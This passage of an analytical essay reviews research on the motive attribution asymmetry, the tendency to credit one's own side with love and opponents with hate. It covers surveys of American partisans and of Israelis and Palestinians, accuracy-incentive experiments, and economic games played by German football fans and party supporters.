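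Threat also predicted ratings of the other party three months later, though more weakly. Hughes and Stewart treat this as some evidence that threat comes first. But the model they report did not control for how harshly people rated the other party at the start. They would have found the same result if the people who felt threatened gave harsh ratings both times.

Ratings of a rival party varied by about a point depending on how threatened the observer felt, so no single correction for exaggerated hostility would work for everyone. Whichever way the causation runs, this complicates the weaker version of Armstrong's claim, that one person's reading of another is at least informative.

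### Twelve dollars for accuracy

If people describe their opponents differently when paid for accuracy, their usual descriptions may not be the most accurate they can give. Waytz and colleagues tested this with 331 Americans from the same website, a fifth of them Republicans. Participants first rated their own party, this time on empathy, compassion, dislike and animosity. Before rating the opposing party, they all read that the researchers would compare their answers with what that party's members had said about their own motives. About half also read that the most accurate participant would receive $12. Since about 164 people were competing for the prize, it was worth an average of about seven cents to each.

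Nobody knew the parties' true motives, so the contest's prize went to answers that matched the opposing party's description of itself, whether or not that description was right. Researchers can judge guesses about votes by a firmer standard than guesses about motives. In *Experimental measurement of misperception in political beliefs*, people earned small payments for guessing how real survey respondents had voted in 2016, and their guesses were less biased than earlier work on beliefs about others had suggested.

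| Ratings of the opposing party | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| No prize | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Prize offered | 4.70 | 4.35 |
| What the opposing party said of itself (estimate) | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The prize reversed the pattern, and participants attributed more love than hate to their opponents. It is less clear whether the prize made them more accurate. The bottom row is an estimate from published averages. Republicans rated their own party 4.02 on love and 4.23 on hate, according to Waytz and colleagues' supplementary material, and the overall averages imply about 4.8 and 4.1 for Democrats. Four fifths of the participants were Democrats guessing about Republicans, so the Republican figures get four fifths of the weight in the estimate.

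The average guess about hate was about 1.1 points too high without the prize and within 0.2 points of the target with it. The average guess about love was about 0.3 points too low without the prize and 0.5 points too high with it. Participants offered the prize were therefore kinder on both questions, but more accurate only about hate. Their guesses were also as scattered as the other group's, with standard deviations of about 1.7 in both. If they had worked out what their opponents would say, their guesses should have been closer together.

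### Why the prize changed the answers

Waytz and colleagues suggest that the prize made people think harder. They cite research in which payment led people to try harder to imagine someone else's point of view. If participants came to see their opponents differently, other opinions should have changed too, and a few did change slightly. People offered the prize were more optimistic that the parties could resolve their disputes (3.52 against 3.14 out of 7) and less inclined to think their opponents' character is fixed (2.86 against 3.08 out of 4). They were not significantly more willing to negotiate or more likely to expect an agreement good for both parties.

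Another explanation is that people who were not offered a prize were expressing loyalty to their party rather than what they believed, which political scientists call expressive responding. For example, a Republican who thinks the economy is doing well may tell a pollster it is doing badly to show disapproval of a Democratic president. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) argue in *You Cannot be Serious* that partisans give answers that suit their party even when they have, or could work out, less flattering information.

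*Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) reviews evidence on whether partisans' survey answers are sincere. In one of Prior and colleagues' experiments, people answering economic questions made errors that favored their party 9.9 percentage points more often than errors that went against it. Paying them for correct answers cut this gap to 3.8 points, and simply asking them to be accurate cut it to 3.4. But neither had any effect when the question included a reminder that George W. Bush was president. In an experiment by Schaffner and Luks, people compared photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. Obama's crowd was unmistakably larger, but 15% of Trump's voters picked Trump's as the larger one, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Probably few of these Trump voters were sincere.

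Some people answer insincerely, but Malka and Adelman doubt that they explain most of the disagreement between the parties. The early experiments mostly used questions that partisans didn't much care about. On five strongly disputed questions, including climate change and voter fraud, the gaps between the parties were mostly 30 to 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third. On questions about COVID-19, payment made no difference. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports that small payments narrowed the partisan divide in belief in news by about 30%.

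In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, 592 Americans rated political messages as true or false for money. Some could earn 50 cents for calling a true message true but would lose $1.50 for calling a false one true. Payment improved their judgements, but substantial partisan bias remained. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by the political scientist Matthew Graham, which suggests that partisans' differing views of the economy after the 2024 election may also have been sincere.

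These studies concern facts and news. The closest evidence on beliefs about the other party comes from *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017), which asked 1,000 Americans what kinds of people support each party. On average, they thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year (the true figure was about 2%) and 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual (about 6%). Ahler and Sood conclude from further experiments that people really believed these figures. The Polarization Research Lab cautions that, on such a polarised subject, a small payment may not be enough to stop people from giving answers that express their partisan feelings rather than their beliefs.

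Loyalty could therefore explain part of the 5.27 for hate. But if payment usually removes only part of a partisan gap, and sometimes none, it would be surprising if a chance at $12 removed so much insincerity that the pattern reversed.

The offer of a prize for correct answers may also have led participants to suspect that the obvious answer was wrong. Malka and Adelman note that people paid for correct answers may give the answer they think the researcher considers correct. Researchers can reduce this problem by mixing questions whose answers favour different parties, but in Waytz and colleagues' study the harsh answer always attributed more hate and less love to the opposing party.

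Accuracy meant matching the opposing party's answers about itself, so the prize may have led people to predict those answers instead of giving their own opinion. Suppose a Democrat believes that Republicans hate Democrats but would never admit it. This person would rate Republican hatred at 5 or 6, but might predict that Republicans would rate their own at 4. Everybody read that their answers would be compared with the opposing party's, but only the people offered the prize had a reason to care. They had also just rated their own party, so they could easily assume that opponents would rate themselves just as favorably.

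The ratings fit this strategy well. Across the whole study, participants rated their own party 4.66 on love and 4.09 on hate, and those competing for the prize guessed nearly the same for their opponents, 4.70 and 4.35. Copying would also explain why they guessed too high on love, because most of them were guessing about Republicans, who had rated their own party lower on love than Democrats had rated theirs.

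The small rise in optimism counts against the idea that people only changed their predictions of what opponents would say, although some may have been keeping their later answers consistent with their earlier, kind ones. Researchers could settle this by asking separately how much the other party acts from hatred and how much its members would say it does, with a prize only for the second question. If only the predictions became kinder, the prize would not have changed people's judgements of motive. Partisans would then know roughly how their opponents explain themselves but disagree because they don't believe the explanation, which would fit the introspection illusion.

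### Unseen affection or a wish to think well of one's side

Waytz and colleagues propose two possible causes of the asymmetry. First, people show affection mostly among family and friends, and anger mostly in front of competitors, where it attracts attention. A Democrat may see Republicans shouting at a televised rally, but not the same people driving a sick neighbour to hospital. Second, people want to think well of their own side, and they can more easily justify fighting opponents who seem incapable of love.

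Both causes could be at work at once, and neither Waytz and colleagues nor Hughes and Stewart tested them separately. The prize doesn't distinguish them either, because it could have made people search their memories for kindness they had overlooked, or made them care more about being right than about their party looking good.

The results on threat give mixed support to the explanation based on motivation. If threat makes people want to think well of their own party, threatened people should have rated it more kindly, but they didn't. They may instead have wanted to think badly of the party that threatened them. But they could also have rated that party more harshly because its anger was more visible to them, if people who feel threatened watch more coverage of it.

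Other research suggests that missing information matters, at least for beliefs about opponents' attitudes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their own views on buying environmentally friendly products and estimated the other party's. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed such products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. A chatbot set up to answer as a Republican also misrepresented Republican views, but less badly than Democrats did, and Democrats who shifted towards its answers became more accurate. If they had misjudged Republicans only because they wanted to, they should have been harder to correct.

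A direct test would change what partisans see of their opponents without changing how much they want to think well of their own side. Researchers could show a random half of partisans a film of their opponents looking after one another. If the asymmetry exists because partisans never see this affection, the viewers should credit their opponents with more love, however loyal they are to their own party. If it comes from wanting to think well of their own side, the film should make little difference.

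Independents offer another test because they see both parties from the outside but have no side to defend. If visibility is the main cause, they should attribute more hate than love to both parties, much as opponents do. If motivation is the main cause, they should rate the parties less harshly than opponents do. Ahler and Sood found something similar to the second pattern in beliefs about who supports each party. Independents were about as accurate as the party's own members, while supporters of the opposing party exaggerated more. This suggests that partisanship matters, rather than distance alone, though partisan news could produce the pattern as well as motivation. In seven of the eight cases Ahler and Sood examined, the people who followed the news most closely had the most distorted beliefs, so more exposure to politics doesn't by itself help people understand opponents better. But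 these findings concern who belongs to each party, not why its members act. The prize contest run by Waytz and colleagues doesn't show how independents explain those motives, because people who favoured neither party were sent to a different study before it began.

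## Israelis and Palestinians explain each other's attacks

Waytz and colleagues asked Israelis and Palestinians about specific acts, whereas the American surveys named no particular conflict. Interviewers reminded people that Palestinians had fired rockets from Gaza into Israel, that Israelis had bombed Gaza, and that many people on each side had supported these attacks, and then asked them why.

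Everyone answered questions about both sides' motives. They were asked whether many Israelis supported the bombing out of love of Israel, and whether they supported it out of hatred of Palestinians. The matching questions about the rockets were on love of Palestine and hatred of Israelis. Answers ran from "certainly no" (1) through "no" (2) and "yes" (3) to "certainly yes" (4), so an average above 2.5 leans towards yes. People could say yes to both love and hate, but they also had to choose which mattered more.

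The researchers interviewed 497 Israelis by telephone, over 90% of whom were Jewish, and 1,266 Palestinians face to face in the West Bank and Gaza. Both samples were representative, unlike the American study's sample of young online volunteers.

The asymmetry appeared on both sides. According to Waytz and colleagues' *Supporting Information*, when people had to choose between love and hate, 72% of Israelis said love mattered more for Israelis, and 90% said hate mattered more for Palestinians. Among Palestinians, 58% chose love for their own side and 83% chose hate for the Israelis. The remaining 28% of Israelis and 42% of Palestinians said their own side acted more from hatred.

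### Disagreeing about love, disagreeing about hate

Both peoples answered about the same two acts, so each side's explanation of the other can be set beside the other's explanation of itself:

| | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| **Why Palestinians supported the rockets** | | |
| Palestinians' answer | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Israelis' answer | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Difference | −1.11 | −0.02 |
| **Why Israelis supported the bombing** | | |
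| Israelis' answer | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Palestinians' answer | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Difference | −0.33 | +1.15 |

On average, Israelis and Palestinians agree almost exactly about how much hatred lay behind support for the rockets, but Palestinians say their side also acted from love of Palestine, which Israelis mostly deny. Their main dispute about the bombing is over hatred, which Palestinians see as a strong motive and Israelis on the whole deny. Palestinians lean towards accepting that Israelis also acted partly from love of Israel.

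The two large gaps are about 1.2 and 1.4 times the typical spread of answers within the groups, while the American parties' gap over hate was about 0.8 times the spread. Armstrong's formula fails more clearly here than in any of the American surveys, although the answers on Palestinian hatred match almost perfectly.

A single asymmetry score does not show any of this. The score is each group's rating of its own side minus its rating of the other side, where each rating is love minus hate. Israelis give their own side +0.80 and Palestinians −1.04, an asymmetry of 1.84. Palestinians give their own side +0.05 and Israelis −0.68, an asymmetry of 0.73. By this measure, Israelis look two and a half times as biased as Palestinians.

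But the order reverses when each side's rating of the other is compared with the other's rating of itself. Israelis put the Palestinian balance 1.09 points lower than Palestinians do, while Palestinians put the Israeli balance 1.48 points lower than Israelis do. The Palestinians' asymmetry is small largely because they readily attribute hatred to their own side, and how they see their own side has no bearing on how well they understand Israelis.

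The scores also don't show which motive the two sides disagree about, which a mediator would need to know. If the answers are accurate, there would be little point in telling Israelis that Palestinians hate them less than they think, because Palestinians report about as much hatred as Israelis suppose. Evidence of Palestinians' attachment to their country would address what the two sides disagree about.

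### Whether a 3 means the same thing in both samples

The match on Palestinian hatred is less certain because Palestinians gave higher answers in general, averaging 3.21 over the four questions compared with 2.73 for Israelis. They may have held stronger views, but they also answered in another language and to an interviewer in the room, either of which could have made "certainly yes" easier to say.

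If the whole half-point difference came from Palestinians' greater readiness to say yes, subtracting it from every Palestinian answer would change the results considerably. Israelis would then overstate Palestinian hatred by about 0.5 points and understate Palestinian love by about 0.6. Palestinians would overstate Israeli hatred by about 0.7 points and understate Israeli love by about 0.8.

That correction is probably too large, but it shows that the exact agreement on hate depends on the two peoples using the scale alike. The gaps of 1.09 and 1.48 in the balance of motives do not depend on this, because subtracting the same amount from love and hate leaves the difference between them unchanged. This is an advantage of the single score, although it conceals a lot.

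The wording of the questions also makes the answers harder to interpret. Love meant love of Israel or of Palestine, which is closer to patriotism than to the kindness towards fellow members that participants in the American study were asked about. People also couldn't answer that the attackers' supporters wanted revenge, or wanted the other side's attacks to stop. An Israeli who thought the bombing was self-defence could have called that love of Israel, or said no to both questions. Up to 13% of Israelis gave no usable answer to a given question, compared with at most 4% of Palestinians.

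Rockets and air strikes are different acts by sides of very unequal power. We can still compare two explanations of the same act, but it would be unwise to conclude from 3.29 and 2.30 that Palestinians hate more than Israelis do. Waytz and colleagues suggest that expressing anger and hatred may be more acceptable among people who are oppressed and want to change their situation. Israelis, by contrast, may have had an incentive to describe a powerful army's bombing as protective. If they understated their side's hatred, the Palestinians' rating of it, 3.45, could be closer to the truth than the Israelis' own 2.30.

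All of these respondents were explaining why "many" of their compatriots supported an attack. They were not reporting their own motives, and they had not fired the rockets or ordered the air strikes themselves.

### Does attributing hatred prevent compromise?

The title of the 2014 paper states that the asymmetry "drives intractable conflict". Most of the Middle East evidence for this claim comes from a survey of another 498 Israelis, who explained why a typical Palestinian supports rocket fire. Their ratings averaged 3.29 for hate and 2.52 for love, and 91% chose hate when they had to pick one.

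The researchers combined the ratings and the forced choice into a bias score, which was higher the more a person favoured hate over love as the explanation. They then correlated it with attitudes to peace. The *Supporting Information* also gives the correlations for the hate rating alone:

| Attitude | Bias score | Hate rating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to negotiate on refugees, Jerusalem and borders | −0.23 | −0.32 |
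| Expects an agreement to be good for both sides | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Optimistic about a peace agreement | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Would vote for a two-state deal | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Expects Palestinians to respond well to a freeze on settlements | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Believes Palestinians cannot change their basic character | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The relationships all run in the direction that Waytz and colleagues predicted, and with nearly 500 people they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. The correlation with willingness to negotiate is −0.23. If both measures were roughly bell-shaped, about 57% of the more biased half would be in the less willing half, compared with 43% of the less biased half. For optimism, the split would be about 53% to 47%. An Israeli's explanation of the rockets is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to that person's views on peace.

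The attribution could still matter despite the weak correlations. Single questions with two or four possible answers are crude measures, which tend to weaken correlations. Nine in ten people also chose hate, so there was little variation in the answers. If everybody in a country smoked, smoking would not explain who got lung cancer there, however many cases it caused. Likewise, a belief in the enemy's hatred could discourage a whole population from compromising without explaining who is a hawk and who is a dove.

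But a survey taken at one time can't establish that. As with the Iraq war, the opposition could have come before the attribution, or something else could have caused both. Perceived threat is an obvious candidate, because it was associated with harsher views of rivals' motives in the American data in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*. The correlations aren't adjusted for any of this. The strongest one may also come partly from measuring the same belief twice, because many people already take hatred to imply something fixed about a person's character.

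Israelis who saw more love behind the rockets were slightly less willing to negotiate (−0.11) and slightly more likely to think that Palestinians can't change (0.13). Waytz and colleagues think that failing to recognise love in an adversary worsens conflict, so we would expect the opposite. Perhaps these Israelis took love of Palestine to mean a determination to have all of the land. Or some respondents may tend to agree with whatever they are asked. Israelis who gave higher ratings for either love or hate were also somewhat more likely to agree that *Israelis* can't change, which is hard to explain as a consequence of their views on Palestinian motives.

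Researchers can show that attributions cause intransigence only by changing the attributions and seeing whether attitudes change too. Waytz and colleagues tried this in the survey by telling a random third of the participants to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks about the conflict, and another third to imagine how that person cares for family and feels pain when a loved one dies. Neither instruction changed how much love or hate people saw behind the rockets, so the experiment could not test whether seeing less hate would change their attitudes. The prize that changed American partisans' answers did not make them significantly more willing to negotiate, and Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that it might work less well in a violent conflict.

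### After October 7

On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel from Gaza, and Israel went to war there. In July 2024, the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PSR), which had run the Palestinian interviews for the 2014 paper, surveyed 1,270 Palestinians for *Palestinian-Israeli Pulse* (2024), a joint poll with Tel Aviv University that also covered 900 Israelis. Respondents said what they thought the other side was trying to achieve, rather than answering the earlier questions about love and hate. Their answers are still judgements about why the other side acted.

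Among Israeli Jews, 66% said the Palestinians' aim on October 7 and in the war was to commit genocide, and 27% said it was to conquer the land and expel the Jews. Among Palestinians, 61% said Israel's aim in the war was genocide, and 27% said it was conquest and expulsion. Only 2% of Palestinians and fewer than 7% of Israeli Jews thought the other side was defending itself.

The pollsters also asked about long-term aims, and this time people answered for their own side as well. The most extreme aim respondents could choose for Israel was to take all the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean and expel the Arabs. For the Palestinians, it was to conquer Israel and destroy much of its Jewish population.

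| Share choosing the most extreme aim | December 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinians, about Israel | 53% | 64% |
| Israeli Jews, about Israel | 18% | 24% |
| Israeli Jews, about Palestinians | 40% | 64% |
| Palestinians, about their own leadership | 24% | 26% |

In 2024, the two gaps between outsiders' and members' answers were 40 and 38 points. The war had widened both, mainly because outsiders' answers became harsher. Israeli Jews became much more likely to attribute the most extreme aim to Palestinians, while Palestinians' answers about their own leaders barely changed. The Israeli shift is not necessarily an error, because an attack like October 7 is evidence about the attackers' aims. But Palestinians were answering about the Palestinian Authority and the PLO, so any Israelis who had Hamas in mind would have been judging a different actor.

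Arab citizens of Israel gave answers much closer to the Palestinians' own than Israeli Jews did. Among Arab citizens, 43% thought that Palestinians wanted only some or all of the territory Israel captured in 1967, and 21% attributed one of the two extreme aims to them. The figures were 47% and 40% among Palestinians, and 13% and 77% among Israeli Jews. Palestinians who had suffered more from the conflict evidently didn't always take a darker view of Israel's aims. In Gaza, where 89% had had a relative killed or hurt in the conflict, 29% attributed moderate long-term aims to Israel, compared with 8% in the West Bank.

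Opponents don't always assume the worst about each other. About half of Palestinians thought that most Israelis believed in a diplomatic way out of the conflict, but only 38% of Israelis did. Most Palestinians also denied that Israelis believed in a military solution, although 54% of Israelis did. Israeli Jews erred in the other direction. Only 15% thought that Palestinians believed in diplomacy, but 48% of Palestinians did. These beliefs are about strategy rather than motive, but they can be checked against the other side's own answers.

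The poll also suggests that people can attribute harsh motives to the other side and still accept a compromise. Only 25% of Israeli Jews supported a detailed two-state peace package. The pollsters calculated that support would rise to 61% if both states also committed to removing incitement from their schoolbooks. This estimate is generous, since it counts as supporters those opponents who said the change would make them more likely to support the deal. Even so, many of the people who became more favorable must have been among the 93% who thought that Palestinians had set out to expel or exterminate them.

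Since then, Israeli and Palestinian willingness to negotiate has diverged. Tel Aviv University's *Peace Index* (2025) found that 30% of Israeli Jews supported talks with the Palestinian Authority in November 2025. Support had not recovered from its fall after October 7, despite a ceasefire and the return of most hostages. PSR (2026) found that support for negotiations among Palestinians had risen notably by August 2026. It links the rise to doubts about whether armed struggle has achieved anything, which people can have without thinking any better of Israel's motives.

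## What rival fans and party supporters do when money is at stake

We can't tell from the surveys whether people overstate their opponents' hatred or understate their own side's. To check, we need evidence that doesn't depend on what people say, such as what they do with money. Someone who hates a rival group should be willing to make its members poorer, at least when it costs nothing extra.

### A game that separates helping from harming

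In most conflicts, the same act helps one side and hurts the other. Researchers model this with a game called the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Two teams of three play, and each player has €40 to keep or contribute. A contribution pays €20 to each member of the player's own team, including the player, and takes €20 from each rival. The contributor ends up €20 worse off than if she had kept the money, while her two teammates gain €40 between them and the three rivals lose €60 between them.

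An observer who sees a player contribute can't tell whether she wants to help her team or hurt the rivals, because either motive would lead her to contribute.

Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) removed the ambiguity by adding a third choice. These are the payoffs in euros that Weisel and Böhm later used:

| Choice | The player | Each teammate | Each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +€40 | 0 | 0 |
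| Help own team only | +€20 | +€20 | 0 |
| Help own team and harm rivals | +€20 | +€20 | −€20 |

A player who cares only about her own money keeps it, while one who cares about her team gives up €20 so that her teammates gain €40. The last two rows pay her and her team the same, so caring about her team gives her no reason to prefer the last one. She would choose it only if she wanted the rivals to lose €60. If all six players choose it, everyone ends up with nothing, whereas if all six help only their own team, everyone gets €60.

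However, a player may harm the rivals because she wants her team to win, even if she doesn't hate them. Helping only her own team puts it €60 ahead, while harming the rivals as well puts it €120 ahead. Researchers who use the game count both motives as outgroup hate, whereas Waytz and colleagues' respondents rated feelings such as dislike and hatred.

When Halevy and colleagues gave players only the original two options, about 30% of the possible contributions went to the harmful pool. With the third option available, about 6% did. Most people who had seemed willing to hurt the other team apparently wanted to help their own. But the researchers had formed these teams in a laboratory, and the players had no reason to dislike each other.

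### Old enemies in football and politics

Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the experiment with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan joined a team with two others who supported the same club. The researchers randomly assigned each team opponents who supported that club too, a club with no special rivalry, or a bitter rival, such as Schalke for Dortmund fans.

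They also invented a version in which hostility means withholding help. A contributor gives €20 either to each member of her own team or to each member of both teams. Including the rivals costs her and her teammates nothing. Weisel and Böhm treat leaving them out as outgroup hate.

In the harm version, 56% of fans helped only their own team, 23% also harmed the rivals, and the remaining 21% or so kept their money. In the help version, 53% helped both teams, 35% helped only their own, and about 12% kept their money.

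A second study used 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's four mainstream parties. Their opponents supported the same party, its natural coalition partner, a mainstream party from the other side of politics, or the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that many Germans regard as neo-Nazi. Weisel and Böhm's statistical models imply roughly these shares of hostile choices among the people who contributed:

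| Opposing team | Fans: harmed rivals | Fans: withheld help | Students: harmed rivals | Students: withheld help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same club or party | 33% | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Weak enmity | 22% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Strong enmity | 33% | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| NPD | – | – | 49% | 85% |

In the first column, football fans who contributed were as likely to take money from supporters of their own club as from supporters of its worst enemy. Those who took from their own side are unlikely to have hated their fellow fans, so they probably wanted to win or had misunderstood the game. A Schalke fan who took money from three Dortmund fans might well have taken it from three strangers who support Schalke, though an observer would naturally attribute the choice to hatred. The study found no sign that rivalry had an effect, but with only about 44 fans in each condition, it could have missed a modest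 one.

The fans, however, withheld help far more often from bitter rivals than from fellow supporters. Of everyone who faced a bitter rival, including those who kept their money, 60% withheld help. The students showed the same pattern more weakly. Weisel and Böhm suggest that people judge harm they cause more severely than harm they allow, and that leaving somebody out feels less like an attack.

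Some of this withholding may reflect indifference rather than hate, because players who are indifferent to their rivals have no reason to include them or leave them out. But indifference alone doesn't explain why fans withheld help much more often from the rivals they disliked most.

Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, had 144 students in Jerusalem play both versions to test whether the two hostile choices have a common source. Those who put more into harming the other team in one version also tended to put more into withholding help in the other, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.72 depending on which version came first. The teams had arbitrary names like "circles" and "triangles", so the common source in this experiment was more likely competitiveness than hatred. Students who first had the chance to help the other team were also less inclined to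 harm it afterwards.

### Why the NPD was different

Against NPD supporters, about half of the students who contributed chose to harm their opponents, and 85% refused them free help. Even in the original game, where helping one's own team always hurt the other, about 51% contributed against NPD supporters and 26% against supporters of their own party, by the models' estimates.

Weisel and Böhm's explanation is that this conflict was about right and wrong, whereas mainstream German parties mostly have milder disagreements and often govern together. Earlier research had found that moral disagreements bring stronger emotions, less tolerance and a greater wish for distance. Reifen Tagar's studies of moral conviction are consistent with this.

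A student could also refuse to give money to NPD supporters because she thought helping them was wrong, without wanting them to suffer. The harmful choice is harder to explain that way, since she could have helped her own team without harming theirs. Still, about half of the contributors chose not to harm the NPD supporters.

The NPD was the only party in the study that supporters of all four mainstream parties saw as morally opposed to them. Weisel and Böhm had expected these supporters to see The Left the same way, but dropped it when they didn't. So the result may partly reflect the NPD's particular history as well as moral conflict in general. The study also excluded the 14 NPD supporters who responded, so it can't show how the NPD's side would have behaved.

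### Two answers about American partisans

American politics is more hostile than mainstream German politics. *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context* (Tappin and McKay, 2019) used the help version to test whether Democrats and Republicans therefore treat each other more like NPD supporters. In two studies with 1,342 usable choices, about 58% of participants helped both parties' teams, 27% kept the money and 15% helped only their own team. Among those who contributed, about one in five withheld help from the other party's team, compared with a third of the German students who faced a strong mainstream rival.

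Most participants thought the other party's voters were much less moral than their own party's, but this had little effect on what they did. In the models, someone who saw no moral difference between the parties had an 8% chance of withholding help, compared with only 17% to 21% for someone who saw the greatest possible difference.

In *Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship*, Lee, Lelkes, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion using several methods. They asked Americans how far they agreed with positive statements about their attachment to their own party (such as saying "we" when they talk about it) and negative statements about the other party (such as feeling good when people criticise it). According to Good Authority, a political science site, 51% scored higher on the positive statements, 35% on the negative ones, and 15% the same on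 both. The exception was people who call themselves independents but lean towards a party, whose partisanship was more negative.

Lee and colleagues also ran a version of Halevy's game with tokens. Participants gave a little more to the fund that harmed the opposing team when they learned that the team came from the other party than when it came from their own. But overall they were no more focused on hurting opponents than on helping their own side. Lee and colleagues describe the two biases as balanced, so their results don't show that hostility is absent.

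In *Hate Trumps Love*, Dimant (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about behaviour. He sorted Americans by whether they loved or hated Donald Trump and paired each with someone who agreed or disagreed. One person in each pair had $10 and the other had $5. The person with $10 could give the other up to $5, take up to $5 from them, or do nothing.

On average, people gave 15% of the maximum to a partner who shared their view of Trump and took 23% from one who didn't. To find out whether this reflected love of allies or hatred of opponents, Dimant ran the game again without politics, using partners who differed only in whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. People gave these partners 12% to 14%, whichever painter the partner preferred. Sharing an opinion of Trump therefore earned a partner almost nothing extra, while holding the opposing opinion cost the partner a lot.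 People's feelings followed the opposite pattern, since they felt much closer to political allies than to partners who shared their taste in paintings, but no more distant from political opponents.

Three differences in design explain much of the conflict between the two studies. First, players in Dimant's game keep every dollar they take. Greed and hostility therefore lead to the same choice, an ambiguity that Halevy and colleagues designed their game to remove. Someone who would like $5 from anyone, but feels less guilty about taking it from a political opponent, would appear to hate opponents. Feeling less guilty is still a bias against opponents, but it is different from paying to hurt them or hurting them for no gain.

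The studies also use different baselines. Lee and colleagues compared how people treated a rival team from the other party with how they treated one from their own. Dimant measured political love and hate against how people treated partners they knew only by their taste in art. Finally, Dimant excluded people who were indifferent to Trump, so the remaining participants had strong feelings about him. They also knew that their partner held the opposite view, which told them more about the partner than a party label would have.

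Dimant also had people play a game in which everybody gains if everybody cooperates. They cooperated less with political opponents, mainly because they wrongly expected those opponents not to cooperate. This result is more direct evidence of error than anything in the surveys of motives, although the participants were predicting behaviour, not explaining it. It also shows how a harsh expectation can come to look true, since an opponent may take a refusal to cooperate for hostility. But expectations of cooperation can't explain why people took from their partners in Dimant's other game, where the partner had no decision to make.

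### Loyal people who don't hate

Observers may be wrong to treat loyalty to one party as a sign of hatred for the other. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, surveyed 1,003 Americans in 2024 and found that partisan strength correlated only weakly, at 0.11 to 0.15, with three measures of hostility: coldness towards the other party, negative views of its supporters' character, and a wish to keep away from them. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the correlation with coldness rose from 0.14 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2024. Even at 0.31, partisan strength accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in coldness.

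The most loyal partisans were still the most hostile on average. But their hostility varied about as much as that of weak partisans, and those with more extreme ideologies tended to be more hostile. People who only leaned towards a party were more hostile than weak partisans. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that leaners were the most negative in their attachment.

In these self-reports, American partisans gave the other party's supporters an average rating of about 24 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Because the correlations are weak, an observer can't tell who is hostile by looking for the keenest party members, but many people may still be hostile.

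### How far the harsh attribution is wrong

Waytz and colleagues' respondents rated the opposing party higher on hate than on love. They were probably wrong if they meant that most of its ordinary supporters are mainly out to hurt their opponents. When American partisans in Tappin and McKay's studies gave up money for their own side, about four in five chose to help the other side as well, though leaving it out would have cost them nothing. Tappin and McKay also cite McConnell and colleagues' finding that people would accept less pay for extra work for an employer from their own party, but didn't demand more to work for one from the other party. According to a Polarization Research Lab summary of five further studies, even the most polarised partisans showed limited intentional harm.

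The harsh view is closer to the truth when people see their opponents as immoral, as with the NPD, when hostility means excluding someone, or when people gain by hurting an opponent. None of these games can establish the correct rating on a seven-point scale of hatred, so they can't show whether a party's members or its opponents rated it more accurately. The games also didn't involve people at war, so they aren't evidence that Israelis and Palestinians misjudge each other's hatred.

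A game may also fail to capture the motives at work in politics. The participants were ordinary supporters, whereas people asked about "the other party" may think of its leaders. A senator could be motivated by hatred even if most of her voters are not. *Who Do You Loathe?* argues that questions about the opposing party greatly overstate partisan animosity because they mix disdain for its politicians with disdain for its voters.

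The stakes were also small. Weisel and Böhm paid only six of their 395 football fans, so each fan's chance at the €40 was worth about 60 cents. A player who takes money from strangers for no benefit also knows that a researcher will see it, whereas a politician who hurts the other party can usually point to a good cause.

In politics, that cause may be sincere. In a Pew Research Center (2022) survey, 78% of Republicans said that the harm done by Democratic policies was a major reason for being Republican, and 76% said the same of the good done by their own party's policies. A Republican who fights a Democratic bill because she thinks it will damage the country may be motivated by neither love of Republicans nor hatred of Democrats, and the game has no option for her motive. Politics also rarely offers the choice that made the game informative. She usually can't defeat the bill without leaving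 the Democrats worse off, so her opponents never see whether she would have preferred to avoid harming them.

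## Rule changes in a legislature and the presumption of obstruction

When Republicans vote against a Democratic bill, Democrats have to decide whether Republicans sincerely object to it or just want to stop Democrats from getting anything done. The answer depends partly on how much Republicans dislike the bill, and researchers can compare Democrats' guesses about that with what Republicans say.

*Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) reports eight studies, with 4,282 participants, of group meta-perceptions, which are people's beliefs about how the other group sees their own group's actions.

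### Who draws the map

One scenario concerns the board that draws a state's voting districts, which the party in control can arrange to win extra seats. In one version, Republicans control the board and Democrats propose to give both parties an equal share. Some Democrats predicted how much a Republican would dislike the proposal, oppose it and find it politically unacceptable, on scales from 1 to 100. Some Republicans gave their own ratings of the same proposal. Other participants read a version with the parties reversed.

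The other four scenarios were about renaming a highway, making governors disclose their tax returns, banning anonymous political donations, and letting the legislature appoint judges in groups. In the first experiment, 408 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk each read one scenario. On all three ratings, they expected much more hostility than members of the other party expressed. Lees and Cikara report an odds ratio of 4.5 for dislike, which would put the average prediction at about 82 if the other party's average rating were 50. Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong.

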